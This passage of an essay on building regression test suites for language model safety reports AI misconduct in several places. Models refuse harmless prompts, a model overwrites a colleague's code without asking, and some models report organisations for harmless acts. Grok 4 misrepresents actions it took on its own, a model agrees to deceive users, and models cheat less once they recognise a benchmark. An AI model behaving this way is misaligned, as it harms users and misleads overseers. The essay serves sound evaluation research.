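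The GPT-4o update also showed that changes which look good separately can do harm together. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since six changes produce 64 possible models. A cheaper approach is to test the combined model and, if a property has fallen, retrain it with one change left out at a time. That takes at most six more models. If $S$ is the combined model's score and $S_{-i}$ is its score without change $i$, then

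$$c_i=S-S_{-i}$$

is the effect of adding that change to the others. If two changes make flattery pay only in combination, leaving out either one removes the problem, so this method identifies both.

### Harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes

A test made up only of harmful requests gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by combining 250 safe questions that sound unsafe with 200 unsafe counterparts. Many of the counterparts differ by only a few words, such as when a question about killing a Python process becomes one about killing a person. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions, and it treated a question about where to buy a can of Coke as a request for illegal drugs. A Mistral model without a safety prompt refused almost none of the safe questions but answered even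 the most unsafe ones, so a test containing only safe questions would have missed its failure.

OR-Bench followed in 2024 with a much larger collection of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Developers can now choose from many more sets. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) uses FalseReject, EvoRefuse, PHTest and OKTest alongside XSTest, and *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) uses TwinPrompt and SGXSTest, which pair harmful prompts with harmless ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) builds each pair around a shared subject and keeps the pairs out of training.

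Including harmless prompts in the suite can change which safety method looks better. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) compares two defenses that resisted attacks about equally well. One trained a Qwen model on thousands of harmful prompts, and the other trained it to disagree with 66 statements about personality, such as "I insult people". When tested on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the first model refused 99% and the second refused 66%. The original model, before either defense was applied, refused 53%.

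Pairs also help to show whether a model has become more discerning or only quicker to refuse. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of malicious requests, up from 76.6% for Sonnet 4.6, but its success rate on legitimate requests fell from 97.3% to 91.6%. Under the same threshold model as for OpenAI's biology tests, Sonnet 4.6 would have refused about 90% of the malicious requests if its refusal threshold had been lowered enough to produce the same 91.6% success rate. Better judgment therefore accounts for roughly 2 or 3 points of the 16-point gain.

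A system prompt in *PsychoSafe* (2026) had a similar effect. It raised refusals of XSTest's unsafe questions from 59.0% to 78.5% and refusals of its safe questions from 13.2% to 24.0%. By the same calculation, about 15 points of the 19.5-point rise in refusals of unsafe questions came from a greater readiness to refuse.

A developer can reasonably demand good scores on both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation between the two (−0.03). On OR-Bench, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts yet complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B did each less than 1% of the time. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, a newer model, has a high rate of harmless responses and one of the lowest over-refusal rates.

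Results for both the harmful and the harmless prompts need a breakdown by the group of people mentioned. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall in one test, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people. An older Llama model refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish. Al Hasan and Biswas also found that their two grading models agreed closely about over-refusal but much less about harmful compliance, so the harmful prompts especially need more than one grader.

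### What the model does

Meng and colleagues found models that refused to discuss private information but completed sentences with real people's email addresses. Models that act as agents can also say one thing and do another. During training, Sonnet 5 overwrote a colleague's saved code fix without asking, on the grounds that the work wasn't "real". Asking the model whether it is acceptable to delete a colleague's work would probably not have revealed this behavior.

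OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a more direct test. The model does a long task in a workspace that users are also changing, then has to undo its own changes without touching theirs. The score depends on whether the users' work survives.

Bias tests can also measure how a model behaves. In one OpenAI test, a simulated user introduces themselves as either Brian or Ashley and makes the same request, such as for a fairy tale. A grader then checks whether the responses differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes. The model never has to say whether it agrees with a stereotype, so a drift toward answering "yes" can't distort the score.

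### The same question from a different user

The warm version of Llama-8B looked almost as accurate as the original except when the user was sad. A suite should therefore contain several versions of each factual question: one plain, one from a sad user, one from a user who states a false belief, and one from a sad user who states a false belief. It should also include a version in which the user's belief is true, because otherwise a model that contradicts everyone would appear to be free of sycophancy.

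With these versions, a developer can separate added sycophancy from a general rise in errors. If $E$ is the error rate, the added sycophancy is

$$\left(E^{\text{new}}_{\text{false}}-E^{\text{new}}_{\text{plain}}\right)-\left(E^{\text{old}}_{\text{false}}-E^{\text{old}}_{\text{plain}}\right).$$

In Ibrahim and colleagues' data, this comes to 3.5 points for Qwen-32B and −1.7 for Mistral-Small. Mistral-Small got much worse for reasons other than increased sycophancy, so it needs a different fix from a model that became more sycophantic.

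Tone needs its own test because a test of factual accuracy can't detect changes in it. For example, people who tried Sonnet 5 before release found it less warm than its predecessor in personal conversations.

### Conversations that respond to the model

A fixed conversation tests one response to a history the model didn't write. Since GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI has also used simulated users who react to what the model says. These tests can reveal problems that the model creates over many turns.

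Single-message tests can miss much of a regression, as Anthropic's results on suicide and self-harm show. Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 handled 98.8% of single risky messages safely, compared with 99.65% for Sonnet 4.6. It handled 63% of long conversations appropriately throughout, down from 74%. Sonnet 5 detected the danger about as often as Sonnet 4.6, but when a user showed distress early in a conversation, its later replies took this into account less consistently.

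Anthropic called the 11-point fall statistically insignificant. If its published margins of error are 95% intervals, the change could be anywhere from a 24-point fall to a 2-point rise, so the lack of significance is not evidence of safety. Conversations that adapt to the model's replies also need larger samples than fixed prompts, because each model version produces a different conversation and the developer loses much of the benefit of comparing versions on identical text.

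The unit of scoring also matters. OpenAI reports the share of messages that follow its policies, whereas Anthropic scores whole conversations. A model that wrote one unsafe message in every 20-message conversation would score 95% by the first method and 0% by the second.

### Tests that the training team doesn't see

A team that trains on a test can no longer use it to detect wider problems, as Anthropic found with blackmail scenarios. OpenAI took both of its prompt-injection tests for GPT-5.4 from data it had used in training, and warned that the scores don't show how the model would handle new attacks. (Prompt injection hides hostile instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email.) Anthropic's alignment tests for Sonnet 5 don't share prompts, tools or detailed scenario designs with training, except where Anthropic notes otherwise.

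Someone outside the training team should also decide when to retire a test. OpenAI announced that it would drop two tests of how well GPT-5.4's written reasoning reveals misconduct, after scores on both fell sharply. It had read the responses by hand and concluded that faulty grading probably explained much of the drop. That may well be right, but a developer who retires tests only after bad results will gradually lose the ones that detect regressions. It is safer to repair the grader, rescore the old and new versions, and publish both results.

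### Automated auditors

These tests measure only behavior that somebody thought to check. Anthropic's auditing tool Petri searches more widely. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, and an auditor model plays the user, invents tools and their results, and tries different approaches, sometimes rewinding the conversation. A judge model scores each transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy and picks out the worst for people to read.

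Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 such descriptions. Some models tried to report their organization for wrongdoing even when the act was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. A developer who scored only misconduct by the user or the company would not have looked for this behavior. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 descriptions and found that Grok 4 sometimes took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned.

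Anthropic ran a larger internal audit of Sonnet 5, with about 2,900 sessions. Most measures improved, but the model had become more willing to deceive users when a system prompt told it to, for instance by denying that it was an AI, though such behavior remained rare.

Once an audit has found a problem, a developer needs to know how common it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for measuring this. The tool analyzes a description of a behavior, generates many scenarios that might bring the behavior out, simulates the conversations and scores each from 1 to 10. The researchers built tests of four behaviors in a few days, including one for delusional sycophancy, and ran them on 16 models. To check the tool, they used hidden system prompts to give models ten odd habits. The tool distinguished these models from ordinary ones for nine of the ten habits. The exception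 was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as often.

Automated audits have their own sources of error. In Bloom, changing the auditor could reduce the measured effect of one habit from about 6 points to 1, so a developer should use the same auditor for both versions of the model. Making the scenarios more realistic can also change what they measure. After Anthropic made the temptations in Petri's scenarios less obvious, several models scored better on unrequested actions, probably because they no longer noticed the temptations.

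### A suite for a warmer model

Suppose a team wants to make an assistant warmer. Before training, it chooses nine scores other than warmth and sets the largest fall it will accept in each. It allows a fall of only 1 point for harmful requests but 5 points for long conversations, which are too expensive to measure as precisely. It also trains a neutral control on the same conversations without the warm rewriting, and it trains both models three times to see how much the results vary.

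The table shows invented results for the warm model the team hopes to release, as percentage-point changes from the current model. The assumed sample sizes are 5,000 harmful requests, 1,000 long conversations, 1,000 tool tasks and 2,000 prompts for each of the other rows.

| Score | Largest allowed fall | Neutral control | Warm model | 95% interval for warm model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
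| Correct answers, plain question | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.6 to +0.6 | pass |
| Correct answers, sad user | 2 | −1.0 | −4.0 | −5.4 to −2.6 | stop |
| Correct answers, false belief | 2 | −1.5 | −8.0 | −9.7 to −6.3 | stop |
| Correct answers, true belief | 2 | 0 | +1.0 | 0.0 to +2.0 | pass |
| Harmful requests handled safely | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.1 to +1.1 | pass |
| Harmless look-alikes answered | 2 | 0 | +1.0 | 0.0 to +2.0 | pass |
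| Bias questions answered correctly | 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.6 to +1.6 | pass |
| Long conversations appropriate throughout | 5 | +1.0 | +3.0 | −0.4 to +6.4 | pass |
| Tool tasks without a destructive action | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 to +1.1 | pass |

The nine changes average −0.7 points, so this model would pass a rule that let the average fall by 2 points. Including a 20-point gain in warmth would bring the average change across all ten scores to +1.35 points. With a separate limit for each property, the model fails because its accuracy with sad and mistaken users has clearly fallen too far.

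The neutral control lost 1.5 points when users stated a false belief, so the warm rewriting caused the other 6.5 points of the loss. The team might therefore keep the conversations but rewrite the responses so that the assistant corrects people kindly. It would then have to run all nine tests again, because the fix could make the model cold or contrary.

Requiring nine passes can also block a good model by chance. If an unchanged model had an 80% chance of passing each test, it would pass nine independent tests only 13% of the time. So the team needs a third result, "undecided", for an interval that includes the limit. The team then collects one larger sample of new prompts and decides on that sample alone. For a score that has fallen exactly to the limit, this second test raises the risk of a wrong pass from 2.5% to at most 5%.

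### Cost, training to the test and models that recognize tests

If the simulated conversations have ten responses each, the suite above needs about 28,000 responses per model, or nearly 200,000 for the current model and six trained ones. A company that trains large models can afford this. Al Hasan and Biswas, at a university, collected more than 7.1 million responses from 21 models, or about 340,000 each. But long tool tasks cost far more than short answers, and people still have to check the graders. A team can run a small version of every test after each minor change and use the full suite only for models it might release.

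A more serious objection is that developers will train to the test, even if they never put its prompts in the training data. A team that tries 20 versions and keeps the one with the best scores is fitting the model to the suite. Anthropic also warns that tests can leak into the training data of later models. Tools like Bloom make it easier to write new scenarios, and a hidden portion of the suite can show whether scores on the visible portion have become inflated. But new scenarios based on the same description may miss whatever that description leaves out.

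Models that recognize tests are the hardest problem. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, that gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark changed how often the models cheated.

| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
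| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less in both conditions, by 23 points without the line but by 46 points with it. A test that models recognize can therefore exaggerate progress, and with a slightly different model it could hide a regression. A developer could roughly estimate this error by running the same tasks on both versions, with and without such a line.

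More realistic tests also help. The changes in Petri 2.0 cut by a median of 47% the rate at which Claude models recognized they were being tested. An add-on called Dish runs audits inside real coding software, with its actual system prompt and tools. Neither eliminates test recognition, so developers also need evidence from ordinary use, such as OpenAI's simulations based on past conversations.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, wants companies to report how much recognition changes behavior. Anthropic found that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this shape a choice. As cheema points out, that figure doesn't reveal whether the choices became safer or by how much.

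### Blocking a release or disclosing the regression

A suite also needs a rule for what happens when a score falls too far. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let concerns about hallucination, deception, reliability or personality block a launch.

Companies often disclose a regression and release the model anyway. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant even though it had regressed on sexual content and self-harm, and relied on safeguards in ChatGPT to limit the sexual content. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 with regressions on suicide and self-harm. It dealt with most of them by changing its chat product's system prompt, and planned to address them in training for later models.

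This flexibility is defensible because a new version may be safer overall, a limit of 2 points is partly arbitrary, and protection outside the model can make up for a weakness inside it. A strict rule might also tempt developers to drop inconvenient tests. But disclosure leaves the decision with the company that wants to release the model, and fixing one product doesn't protect people who use the model elsewhere. In the long conversations about self-harm, Sonnet 5 responded appropriately 90% of the time with the chat product's system prompt and 63% without it. A company that builds its own service on the model gets the lower rate unless it writes similar instructions.

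Outside auditors could make either kind of rule more credible. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the nonprofit AVERI to promote independent safety audits of the leading AI companies, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Similarly, Anthropic handed development of Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that people at other companies would trust the results.

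It is probably best to block releases for regressions that could seriously hurt someone, such as worse responses to suicidal users, and to require companies to disclose milder ones, such as a cooler tone. The limits should apply to every form in which customers can use the model. If a company overrides a limit, it should publish the score, the limit and its reason for the override, so customers can decide whether to stay with the older version.
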